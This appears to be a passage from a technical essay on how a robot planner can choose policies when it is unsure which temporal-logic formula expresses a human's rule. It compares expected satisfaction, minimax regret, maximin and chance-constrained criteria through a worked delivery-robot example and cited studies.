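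Fushimi and colleagues would show the user the candidate formulas, with a trajectory for each, instead of choosing the top one automatically. The user could then spot an unintended reading before the robot moves. In another of their examples, the top two formulas have nearly equal probabilities. The instruction tells the robot to reach B and then either C or D "while avoiding A". The most likely reading, with a probability of 0.500, makes A off limits for 15 seconds after B, whichever place the robot chooses. The next, with 0.479, makes A off limits only if the robot chooses D. A small change in the parser's scores could reverse the order of the two readings and change the robot's route.

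Their program found every reading that the researchers had identified by hand in 12 test sentences. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings of the five ambiguous sentences and returned three formulas that matched none of them. Merging can't restore a reading that the translator didn't produce.

### What merging leaves unsolved

Rewriting rules can miss equivalent formulas. An exact test is to search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Roy and Huang use this test to discard duplicates while they narrow down a set of formulas by asking a person to label traces. An agent that assigns probabilities to formulas must also add the duplicate's probability to that of the formula it keeps, because otherwise it would lose part of the probability of the requirement that both formulas express.

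The test can also consider only the traces that the robot could produce in its environment. If the only route to the customer passes through a scanner that reads every parcel, candidates 2 and 3 agree on every possible run, so a planner can treat them as the same candidate even though they are logically different.

Merging by similarity of wording is riskier. Sundarsingh and colleagues build formulas piece by piece. In one of their examples, half of a language model's valid answers are "pick up the red box", a quarter are "pick up the red package" and the rest are "pick up the green bottle". Their program merges the first two because their wording is similar enough, which raises the red box's share to 0.75. The merge is correct if both phrases refer to the same object, but in a room with a red box and a separate red package, it would combine two different tasks.

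Merging equivalent formulas also can't correct a score that depends on how a formula is written. The clause-counting score of Shah, Kamath and colleagues rises even when an added clause is redundant. The clause ¬d U s already requires a scan, so adding F s, "eventually scan", doesn't change which traces satisfy the formula, but it still raises the formula's likelihood with every demonstration that fits. Adding the scores of the two versions keeps this unearned advantage over other candidates. To remove it, the learner would have to put formulas into a standard form before scoring them.

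Finally, some candidates are close in meaning but not equivalent. The examples in *LTLGuard* (2026) show that a single requirement can have several plausible formalizations that differ in substance. One version might forbid corridor c for the whole errand and another only until delivery. No equivalence test will merge them, so they still split the support for keeping the robot out of the corridor on its way to the customer, and a formula without any such rule can come out as the most likely.

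## Maximizing expected satisfaction

An agent that averages over its whole belief avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to pick a single winner. It calculates each policy's expected satisfaction, which is the average of the satisfaction probabilities pᵢ with the beliefs bᵢ as weights:

b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ

The agent follows the policy with the highest total. If one candidate specification forbids corridor c for the whole errand and another forbids it only until delivery, a route around the corridor satisfies both, so the agent's beliefs in both candidates add to that route's total.

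For the delivery robot, the totals are:

| Plan | Calculation | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Short route through the corridor | 0.55 × 1 | 0.55 |
| Long route | (0.55 + 0.30) × 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Long route with scan | (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.15) × 0.6 | 0.60 |

The robot therefore takes the long route without scanning. Compared with the short route, this loses 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 through late deliveries under candidate 1 but gains 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 under candidate 2. Adding a scan would gain 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 under candidate 3 but lose 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 under the other two. Choosing randomly between plans can't help, because the result is an average of their totals, which can't exceed the higher one.

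### The total as a probability of success

If the belief is right, a policy's expected satisfaction is the probability that a run satisfies the true formula. Candidate i is the true formula with probability bᵢ, and in that case the run succeeds with probability pᵢ. Exactly one candidate is true, so the overall probability of success is the sum of the products bᵢpᵢ. With these three plans, the robot can't do better than 0.68 unless it learns more about what the human wants.

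The belief must include the true formula and be calibrated, meaning that across many tasks, about 15 percent of the candidates the agent gives a probability of 0.15 are true. The calculation also assumes that the environment behaves the same way whichever formula is true. If people who insist on a scan also tend to set tighter deadlines, 0.6 is too high for candidate 3.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophical text on decision theory, argues for averaging because a good decision rule should take into account every outcome an act might have, weighted by its probability, instead of only the best, the worst or the most likely. The most-likely criterion leaves out 45 percent of the delivery robot's belief. However, the argument concerns utility, a measure of how good each outcome is, so it supports expected satisfaction only if all successes are equally good and all failures equally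 bad.

### The same choice in terms of regret

An agent can reach the same decision by minimizing its expected regret. A plan's regret under a candidate specification is the highest satisfaction probability any plan can achieve minus the plan's own. In the delivery example, the highest achievable probabilities are 1, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Plan | Regret under candidate 1 | Regret under candidate 2 | Regret under candidate 3 | Average, weighted by belief |
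|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Long route | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Long route with scan | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |

The long route has the lowest average regret as well as the highest expected satisfaction. Minimizing average regret is always equivalent to maximizing expected satisfaction. If mᵢ is the best achievable value for candidate i, the average regret is the sum of bᵢ(mᵢ − pᵢ), or the sum of bᵢmᵢ minus the sum of bᵢpᵢ, and the sum of bᵢmᵢ is the same for every policy. Here the sum of bᵢmᵢ is 0.55 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.88, so each average regret in the table is 0.88 minus the plan's expected satisfaction. A robot that knew the true formula before it set out would succeed with probability 0.88.

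Decision theorists have long known this equivalence. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that minimizing expected regret always ranks acts the same way as maximizing expected utility.

It also explains why Shah, Li and Shah call expected satisfaction "minimum regret". The name fits average regret but is easy to confuse with minimax regret, which minimizes a policy's largest regret without using the belief. Shah, Li and Shah mention minimax regret only as earlier work on uncertain rewards, and consider their criterion the natural one for rules inferred from demonstrations. In later work on interactive training, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah use expected satisfaction whenever no teacher is available to judge the robot's runs.

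### Counting candidates instead of weighting them

Maximum coverage ignores the belief and adds up the candidates' satisfaction probabilities, which gives the average number of candidates that a run satisfies. Of the three delivery candidates, the short route satisfies 1.0 on average, the long route 1.6 and the long route with scan 1.8, so the robot takes the long route and scans the parcel.

Counting gives the same ranking as expected satisfaction would if each candidate had probability one third. It therefore more than doubles the weight of candidate 3, whose actual probability is 0.15.

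As in case 4, the count also depends on how often a rule is listed. "Eventually deliver" can be written as F d, F F d, true U d, ¬G ¬d or d ∨ F d, which all mean the same thing. These are the totals if a learner lists one, three or all five of these versions alongside candidates 2 and 3:

| Versions of candidate 1 on the list | Short route | Long route | Long route with scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
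| Three | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Five | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Each row has a different winner, although the rules are the same throughout. Expected satisfaction doesn't change, because the versions split candidate 1's probability of 0.55. Shah and Shah specify in their poster that coverage counts "unique formulas", which solves the problem only if formulas with the same meaning count as one.

Counting satisfied rules is suitable when the rules come from several experts. Shah, Li and Shah cite Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, for this case. Kim and colleagues asked 36 people to solve benchmark problems about air travel and satellites and describe their strategies, such as visiting each city at most once. The experimenters translated 53 of the 72 strategies into formal preferences and gave them to a planner, with a penalty for violating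 them.

Each strategy carried the same total penalty, 20 percent of the problem's estimated cost. For the seventeen strategies that needed several preferences, the experimenters divided the penalty equally among the preferences, so a strategy gained no extra weight by needing more formulas. On the numerical and scheduling problems, the strategies reduced the cost of the plans by between 10 and 16 percent. But the planner apparently handled one strategy at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well counting works for reconciling experts who disagree.

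A planner should merge equivalent formulas when they are guesses about one person's rule, but when they come from a panel of experts, it should count each expert's formula separately. If three of four experts want the plates set down first, merging their identical formulas would turn a three-to-one majority into a tie.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) looks for strategies that maximize the number of formulas satisfied in the worst case, whatever the environment does, instead of the average number. Users can also give each formula a value and have the planner maximize the total. In the paper's example, a robot has five rooms to visit. One path always leads to room 1. On the other, the environment determines whether the robot can visit rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5. The robot should go to room 1 if it has to commit in advance to particular rooms, but if only the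 final count matters, it should take the other path, which guarantees two rooms.

Beliefs can serve as the values. Suppose the human wants the robot to visit just one of the five rooms, and each room has a 0.2 probability of being the right one. The path to two rooms then gives the robot a 0.4 chance of satisfying the true formula, whichever two they are, compared with 0.2 for the path to room 1.

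For the delivery robot, however, worst-case planning selects the short route through the corridor, the only route on which the robot can't be late. This route guarantees that the robot satisfies candidate 1. The others guarantee nothing, because in their worst runs the parcel doesn't arrive on time. Worst-case planning therefore protects against delays but not against the 45 percent chance that the corridor is off limits. When the odds of a delay are known, averaging over the possible outcomes seems more sensible.

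### One price for every failure

One objection to expected satisfaction is that it treats all failures as equally bad. The robot can fail on the short route only by entering a forbidden corridor, and on the route with a scan only by being late. The long route's failure probability of 0.32 combines a 0.20 chance of being late with a 0.12 chance of handing over an unscanned parcel when the human required a scan. A robot that chooses the long route over the route with a scan accepts this 12 percent chance of breaking a prohibition to halve its chance of being late. Many people would not make that trade if the scan were a safety check.

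Boutilier (2003) identifies a more general difficulty, that decisions made by averaging over uncertain preferences depend on how each possible utility function is represented. Making success worth 2 points instead of 1 does not change the ranking of plans under a single known formula, but it can when the agent averages over several. Suppose success is worth 2 points under candidate 3 and 1 point under the others. The route with a scan then scores 0.6 × (0.55 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.15) = 0.69, while the long route still scores 0.68. The robot would now scan the parcel, although its ranking of the plans under each candidate is unchanged.

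This objection applies to the scores, which an agent can change without giving up averaging. If someone knows how bad each kind of failure is, the agent can assign penalties to match and minimize the expected penalty. When nobody knows, giving every success 1 point and every failure 0 is a reasonable default, and it makes the average score a probability. It is still an assumption about what matters to people, and the demonstrations may provide no evidence for it.

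### Dependence on the belief

The robot's choice also depends on having good probabilities. If b₃ is the probability of candidate 3, the long route succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − b₃), while the route with a scan always succeeds with probability 0.6. The two are equal when b₃ is 0.25. Above that, the robot should scan. The short route beats the long route only if candidate 1 is more than four times as probable as candidate 2. These examples show a belief in each region:

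| Belief in candidates 1, 2 and 3 | Short route | Long route | Long route with scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Halpern and Leung describe a more extreme case. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, it has broken one cupcake, which the client will accept. If they are fifteen feet high, it has broken ten, which the client won't accept. Continuing is worth 10,000 points with one broken cupcake and −10,000 with ten, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. Opening the box to check is worth 5,001 with one broken cupcake and −4,999 with ten. If the two heights are equally likely, checking is best. If the probability of the higher stairs rises to 0.51, the robot should go back, and if it falls to 0.49, the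 robot should continue without checking.

Such a switch does little harm if the probabilities are almost right, because the options have nearly equal value near the threshold. At 0.51, checking earns the robot only 99 points less than going back. Similarly, if candidate 3 really has a probability of 0.30, a delivery robot that still believes 0.15 succeeds with probability 0.56 instead of 0.60. Larger errors do more harm. If the real probability is 0.50, the robot's chance of success on the long route is 0.40, a third less than with a scan.

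Learned beliefs can easily contain errors of this size. Shah, Kamath and colleagues describe their clause-counting score as a proxy for the true likelihood, which depends on facts about the demonstrators that the learner doesn't know. Each clause in a formula doubles its score. The delivery candidates have one, two and three clauses, so a single new demonstration that satisfies all three candidates multiplies their weights by 2, 4 and 8. The belief changes from 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34, and the robot starts scanning parcels, even though the demonstrator may have scanned the parcel only out of habit. With the alternative score, which treats all fitting formulas alike, the same demonstration would leave the belief unchanged and the robot would not scan.

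A similar difference appeared in the simulated navigation task. With more demonstrations, the clause-counting score concentrated the belief on fewer formulas, while the alternative score did not. The learner's confidence therefore depended on the scoring rule as well as the evidence.

Beliefs based on a language model's repeated translations have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that 77.8 percent of GPT-5.2's STL translations were wrong when its repeated answers disagreed, about twice the rate for unanimous answers. Unanimous answers were therefore right only about 63 percent of the time, so the planner should give such an answer a probability of about 0.63. The remaining 0.37 belongs to formulas that the model never produced, which the planner can't include in its average.

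One reply is that an agent's belief needs to be only accurate enough to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The long route remains best for any belief that gives candidate 3 a probability below 0.25 and makes candidate 1 less than four times as probable as candidate 2. A designer can calculate these limits and check whether different priors or scoring rules lead to beliefs on opposite sides of them. If they do, the choice of route depends on the assumptions behind the belief. Halpern and Leung propose keeping several weighted probability distributions and choosing the act whose worst weighted expected regret is smallest. They point out that having no idea which hypothesis is true is different from believing that all are equally likely.

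### Errors that repeat

The probability of success on one run doesn't show how successes and failures are distributed over many runs. Delays vary from run to run, but the human's intention stays the same. If a robot always takes the short route, there is a 45 percent chance that it breaks the true rule every time and a 55 percent chance that it never does. Its expected number of successes over 100 deliveries is 55, but the actual number is either 100 or 0. A robot that always scans has an expected 60 successes, and the actual number is usually close to that whichever candidate rule is true.

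The effect is already visible with two deliveries. The following table assumes that the robot uses the same plan both times, gets no feedback and has independent delays:

| Plan | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success | Chance of two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Long route | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Long route with scan | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

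The long route has the most successes on average, the route with a scan is the most likely to succeed at least once, and the short route is, by a small margin, the most likely to succeed both times. The robot can also spread the risk by using different plans. If it takes the long route once without a scan and once with one, its chance of at least one success rises to 0.87.

If each successful delivery is worth the same regardless of how many others succeed, only the average matters, and the long route is still the right choice. A hospital that needs at least one of two identical parcels to arrive should prefer a different plan. A company that would lose a customer after a series of violations should too, because a long series is much more likely on the short route than it would be if errors were independent.

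In practice, someone may see the robot take the short route and object to its use of the corridor, which rules out candidate 1. The belief in candidates 2 and 3 then becomes two thirds and one third. One third is above the 0.25 threshold, so the robot should scan the next parcel. If nobody checks the route, the robot can go on breaking the rule indefinitely. In Shah, Li and Shah's table-setting simulation, which had no feedback, the robot that planned for the most likely formula broke the same ordering rule, missing from that formula, in about half of its 20,000 runs.

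## Minimizing the largest regret

Expected satisfaction depends on probabilities that a learner may have estimated badly. Minimax regret needs only the list of candidate formulas. A policy's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best possible result if that candidate is true, and the minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest.

Halpern and Leung credit the idea to Niehans and to the statistician Leonard Savage. According to Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Savage suggested the criterion but did not endorse it. Regan and Boutilier apply it to MDPs in which the user has given only a range for each reward. Their definition has three stages, which carry over to a finite set of formulas:

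1. The regret of a policy under candidate i is mᵢ − pᵢ, the best achievable satisfaction probability minus the policy's own.
2. The policy's largest regret is the maximum of mᵢ − pᵢ over all the candidates.
3. The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

If that smallest value is δ, then no other policy's probability of satisfying the true formula exceeds the chosen policy's by more than δ, even if the other policy was chosen with knowledge of that formula. The guarantee holds for any belief, as long as the true formula is on the list. Minimizing the average regret instead of the largest would be the same as maximizing expected satisfaction.

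In the delivery example, the largest regret is 0.8 for the short route (under candidate 2), 0.6 for the long route (under candidate 3) and 0.4 for the long route with scan (under candidate 1), so the robot takes the long route and scans the parcel.

### Mixing the plans

Each of the three plans has its largest regret under a different candidate, so the robot can reduce its largest regret by choosing among them at random. If it takes the short route with probability 0.20, the long route with probability 0.25 and the long route with scan with probability 0.55, its satisfaction vector is (0.73, 0.53, 0.33). Each entry is 0.27 below the best achievable value (1, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively), so the largest regret falls from 0.4 to 0.27.

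No other mix of these plans has a smaller largest regret. If the candidates had probabilities 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, each plan would have an expected satisfaction of 0.60, and so would any mix of them. A robot that knew the true formula would succeed with probability 0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.87. Every mix would therefore have an average regret of 0.27, and its largest regret can't be smaller than its average. These probabilities lie exactly on the thresholds where the plan with the highest expected satisfaction changes.

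With the robot's actual belief, the mix has an expected satisfaction of 0.61, slightly above the 0.60 of always scanning and well below the 0.68 of the long route. The robot accepts less expected satisfaction than the long route offers in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the belief.

### Whether to randomize over a possible violation

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent generally has to randomize to hedge against several possible models. For the delivery robot, this means driving through a possibly forbidden corridor in one run out of five, whereas always scanning would break no prohibition.

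The guarantee of 0.27 also applies only before the robot makes its random choice. Once it has picked the short route, its regret under candidate 2 is 0.8, and the fact that it usually picks another route doesn't help a person who finds it in a forbidden corridor. If the robot chooses again for each delivery, it has an 89 percent chance of entering the corridor at least once in ten deliveries, whereas if it chooses once and keeps to that plan, it has a 20 percent chance of entering the corridor every time.

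Randomizing is easier to defend when every plan in the mix is acceptable in itself. Suppose the designer rules out corridor c altogether but still measures regret against the original best values. The best remaining mix is a fair coin toss between the long route with and without a scan:

| Plan | Largest regret | Expected satisfaction | Chance of entering the corridor | Chance of breaking a prohibition in the true formula |
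|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Long route | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Long route with scan | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix of all three | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss between the long routes | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.06 |

The coin toss weakens the guarantee by only 0.03. With it, the robot stays out of the corridor, succeeds more often and halves its chance of breaking a prohibition, so the coin toss seems the better choice in practice. The robot still sometimes delivers an unscanned parcel, which would be hard to justify if the scan were a safety check.

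Some agents can't randomize easily, as Halpern and Leung point out, and some designers won't want them to. Rigter and colleagues recommend minimax regret for settings such as medicine, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it. Regulators could examine a randomized policy's fixed probabilities in advance, but they might object to treating identical patients differently by chance. Without randomization, the delivery robot can get its largest regret no lower than 0.4.

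### The linear program

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves even large ones efficiently. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of taking the short route, the long route and the long route with scan. The robot's problem is to minimize δ subject to these constraints:

- Candidate 1: 1 − (x + 0.8y + 0.6z) ≤ δ
- Candidate 2: 0.8 − (0.8y + 0.6z) ≤ δ
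- Candidate 3: 0.6 − 0.6z ≤ δ
- x + y + z = 1, with none of the three negative

The solution is the mix above, with δ = 0.27.

A realistic environment has far too many policies to list. Etessami and colleagues instead solve for the expected number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. For every state, expected departures minus expected arrivals must equal the probability of starting there. In a product MDP with a deadline, every run ends in a state that shows which candidates the run has satisfied, so pᵢ is the total expected number of arrivals in the end states that satisfy candidate i. The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to find mᵢ. It then minimizes δ subject to these departure and arrival equations and the constraint mᵢ − pᵢ ≤ δ for each candidate. To recover the policy's probability of taking an action in a state, it divides the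 expected count for that action by the total for all actions in that state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, although long formulas can make the product very large.

The problem is much harder when rewards vary over continuous ranges, because stage 2 then covers infinitely many reward functions. Only the combinations with every reward at the top or bottom of its range matter, but there are too many to list. Regan and Boutilier tested their method on random MDPs with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 rewards, which gives 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion.

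Regan and Boutilier start with a few constraints and find the best policy for those. A second program then searches for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret, and adds them as a new constraint. The two steps alternate until the search finds no violated constraint. The search takes the most computation because the rewards and the rival policy are both unknown and the objective multiplies them. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of a state and an action, so exact solutions were feasible only for small MDPs. An approximation that relaxed those variables gave average errors well under 10 percent.

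Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that the continuous problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Oh and Kim's method lists all the policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. Its running time grows linearly with the number of such policies, which can be very large. A finite set of formulas avoids this difficulty because the planner needs just one best value for each formula and can compute them all beforehand.

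Rigter and colleagues consider agents that are unsure of the environment's transition probabilities. They report that exact minimax regret is intractable even for a finite list of models if the uncertainties depend on one another. In this setting, the same policy visits states at different rates in different models. When only the formula is uncertain, however, a single set of flows gives the policy's satisfaction probability for every candidate formula.

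### Candidates with tiny probabilities

Because minimax regret ignores the belief, a candidate with probability 0.001 counts as much as one with probability 0.600. Suppose the three delivery candidates had probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. The long route would satisfy the true formula with probability 0.80. A robot that minimizes its largest regret without randomizing would still scan every parcel and succeed with probability only 0.60.

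An absurd candidate can do more damage. Suppose the learner adds G ¬d, "never hand over the parcel", with a probability of 0.001. A robot that delivers on time with probability q has a regret of 1 − q under candidate 1 and q under the new candidate. The larger of the two is smallest, at 0.5, when the robot fails to deliver half of its parcels. Learners that spread small probabilities over many formulas could easily produce a candidate like this. Dropping the least likely candidates before planning would remove it.

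Halpern and Leung offer a different remedy, which is to multiply each regret by a weight before taking the maximum. The most plausible hypothesis has weight 1 and the others have less. If the delivery robot divides each candidate's probability by the largest one, the weights are 1, 0.55 and 0.27. The largest weighted regrets are then 0.44 for the short route, 0.20 for the long route and 0.40 for the long route with scan, so the robot takes the long route. The absurd candidate would have almost no influence. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) presents this method as a smooth transition between ordinary minimax regret, which results when all the weights are equal, and expected utility, which results when only one probability distribution remains.

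The weights can also change as evidence comes in. In Halpern and Leung's story of the robot that dropped its cupcakes, the robot using ordinary minimax regret opens the box to check, because checking has a largest regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for continuing or going back. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 of the 1,000 cupcakes are intact. This makes ten broken cupcakes less plausible than one, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,900, and the robot now continues without checking. Without weights, ten broken cupcakes would count fully even if the first 990 were known to be intact. With weights, however, the choice again depends on how well the robot has judged the hypotheses.

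Minimizing the largest regret gives rare cases full weight, which some researchers see as an advantage. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner scores almost perfectly on average, so training for average reward may not correct it. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximize regret would choose ones with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on random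 mazes, but it still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

This argument applies only partly to uncertain formulas. A maze that makes up 0.1 percent of the training set may be common once the agent is in use, so its frequency in training is a poor guide to its importance. But if a belief over formulas is calibrated, a candidate with probability 0.001 is the true formula in only one of every thousand tasks. A single policy can also be optimal in every maze, because the mouse can see the cheese. The delivery robot can't see which formula is true, so protecting against one candidate leads to worse results under another. The case for ignoring probabilities is therefore strongest when they come from demonstrations or language-model outputs that poorly represent what people want.

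### Dependence on the available options

Another well-known objection is that an option nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Suppose there are two candidates and two plans:

| Plan | Satisfaction vector | Largest regret with A and B only | Largest regret after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | (0, 0.6) | (not available) | 0.70 |

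With only A and B available, A is better. Adding plan C raises the best achievable value for the second candidate from 0.5 to 0.6, which increases A's regret there by 0.1. B's largest regret is under the first candidate, so it doesn't change. B is now the best choice, although C is the worst of the three. If the agent can randomize, the effect is smaller. The probability of B in the best mix rises from 45 to 64 percent, and C is never used.

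Halpern and Leung show the same reversal with the cupcakes. They add a gamble that doubles the gains and losses of continuing. The largest regret rises to 14,999 for checking but stays at 10,000 for continuing, so the robot now prefers continuing to checking. The gamble's largest regret is 20,000. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because it scores each option separately.

Defenders can reply that the new option is relevant because C satisfies the second candidate with probability 0.6, so A falls further short than it seemed to. Under one of Halpern and Leung's axioms, adding an option can change the ranking only if that option is strictly better than every existing one under at least one hypothesis. In an MDP, the options are all the policies that the environment permits, so mentioning another plan cannot reverse the ranking.

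The designer still has to decide which policies to include in the comparison. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the options that set the standard to differ from those that the agent may choose. If the designer has closed corridor c to the delivery robot but the short route still sets the standard for candidate 1, the best mix scans half of the parcels. If the designer also removes the short route from the comparison, the best value for candidate 1 falls from 1 to 0.8, and the robot should scan three quarters of the parcels. Removing the route seems fairer if the robot could never have used the corridor, and keeping it seems fairer if the designer closed the corridor only as a precaution. A designer who uses minimax regret should state which standard applies.

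### Worst-case satisfaction

A simpler way to plan without probabilities is maximin, which maximizes the lowest entry in the satisfaction vector. Maximin also selects the long route with scan for the delivery robot, because that plan's lowest entry is 0.6 and the other two plans' lowest entries are zero. A plan's maximin score doesn't depend on what other policies could have achieved, so adding options can't reverse the ranking of existing ones.

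Maximin works poorly when one candidate is hard to satisfy. Suppose the scanner is so slow that the robot is on time in only one run out of ten when it scans. Maximin still selects the scan, since 0.1 is better than zero, even though nine parcels out of ten then arrive late. Minimax regret selects the long route without a scan, whose largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.9 for scanning. If no policy could satisfy candidate 3, every policy would have a lowest entry of zero and maximin would rank them equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a related problem in training, where optimizing the worst-case return can leave an agent with the wrong goal if some situations offer little return whatever it does.

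Minimax regret has the opposite weakness. Regret is always small under a rule that is hard to satisfy, however much harm the robot does by breaking it. In the slow-scanner example, the long route has a regret of only 0.1 under candidate 3, although the robot would hand over an unscanned parcel in 80 percent of its runs.

Rigter and colleagues say worst-case planning is often too conservative, and Regan and Boutilier found some support for this in simulations. Their program asked about individual rewards and chose a new policy after each answer. The policies chosen by minimax regret performed much closer to the best policy for the true rewards than those chosen by maximin. Some of this advantage came from better questions, because the program also used each criterion to decide what to ask.

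### Regret about a human partner or an unknown map

Researchers have also used regret in temporal-logic planning when the formula is known. Reactive synthesis constructs a strategy that achieves a task whatever another agent does. *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022) applies it to a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks on a table it shares with a person. Building near the person takes 1 unit of energy if the person cooperates and 7 if the person interferes. Building out of the person's reach always takes 5.

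| Where the robot builds | Regret if the person cooperates | Regret if the person interferes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the person | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Out of reach | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A worst-case planner avoids the person, because the worst-case result is 5 that way and 7 if the robot builds nearby. Minimizing the largest regret makes the robot build nearby and give the person a chance to help. The robot must still finish the arch within a fixed energy budget whatever the person does, so the planner minimizes regret only among strategies that guarantee this. In a test with a real arm, the robot began near the person, who removed a supporting block. The robot then moved away and finished the arch there, using 6 units of energy instead of the 4 it would have used by avoiding the person from the start.

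These strategies must depend on the person's past actions, so computing them takes a lot of time and memory. With an energy budget of 18, the arch problem took about 15 minutes and 22 gigabytes of memory. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, reduced memory use by representing whole sets of states as Boolean functions. In one series of tests, their program used at most 860 megabytes for budgets up to 80, while the earlier approach needed more than 9 gigabytes for a budget of 35.

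*To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses regret to plan for a robot with a known task and an incomplete map. In one example, a wall may block a short cut. Going to look takes 2 extra units if the wall is there and saves 7 if it isn't. A worst-case planner sends the robot the long way round, while a planner that minimizes the largest regret sends it to look.

In both problems, the robot can try the promising option because it soon sees whether the person is helping or whether the wall exists, and it can still change its plan. The delivery robot gets no such signal on its own. It could drive into corridor c and wait to see whether anyone objects, but by then it might already have broken the rule.

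## Satisfying enough candidates to bound the risk

Minimax regret gives even the least likely candidates full weight, while expected satisfaction sets no limit on the risk of breaking the human's rule. A designer who wants to decide in advance how much of that risk is acceptable can use one of several decision rules, some of which have similar names but guarantee different things.

### Four conservative rules

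In these rules, δ is the risk that the designer tolerates, such as 0.2:

- To satisfy all candidates, the agent follows the policy that is most likely to satisfy their conjunction. This rule doesn't use δ.
- To satisfy a kept set, the agent goes down the list from the most probable candidate and stops when the candidates it has kept have a combined probability of at least 1 − δ. It then plans for the conjunction of those candidates.
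- Under a chance constraint, the agent may use only policies whose probability of breaking the true rule is at most δ. Among these, it follows the one that does best on another measure, such as cost or the number of deliveries.
- Under worst-fraction averaging, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), the agent looks at the part of its belief where a policy does worst, for example the worst 20 percent, and averages the policy's satisfaction probabilities over that part. It follows the policy with the highest average.

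A delivery robot that tries to satisfy all three candidates takes the long route and scans the parcel. Trying to satisfy every candidate is useless if the list also includes an absurd one such as "never hand over the parcel", because no run can then satisfy them all. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, describe the same difficulty for robots that learn about obstacles from demonstrations, where the set of possible obstacles is often so large that no path avoids them all.

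Dropping unlikely candidates removes this obstacle but adds a risk that can be bounded. If the kept candidates have a combined probability of B, and a policy satisfies their conjunction with probability q, then the policy satisfies the true formula with probability at least B × q. When q is 1, the risk of failure is at most 1 − B, which is no more than δ. When q is below 1, the risk can exceed δ. At δ = 0.2, the delivery robot keeps candidates 1 and 2, so B is 0.85. The long route satisfies both in 80 percent of runs, so it succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. To hold the risk of failure to 0.2, the robot would have to be on time in about 94 percent of runs.

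### The published "chance constrained" criterion

Shah and colleagues call one of their four criteria "chance constrained" and describe δ as the maximum probability of failure. Under this criterion, the agent keeps the most likely candidates as above and maximizes the sum of their satisfaction probabilities, weighted by the belief, but it never checks how likely the resulting policy is to fail.

At δ = 0.2, the weighted sums over candidates 1 and 2 are 0.55 for the short route, 0.68 for the long route and 0.51 for the long route with scan. The robot takes the long route, which fails the true formula with probability 0.32. The following table compares this criterion with planning for the conjunction of the same kept set:

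| δ | Candidates kept | Plan for their conjunction | Plan under the published criterion | Its probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | Long route with scan | Long route | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 1, 2 and 3 | Long route with scan | Long route | 0.32 |
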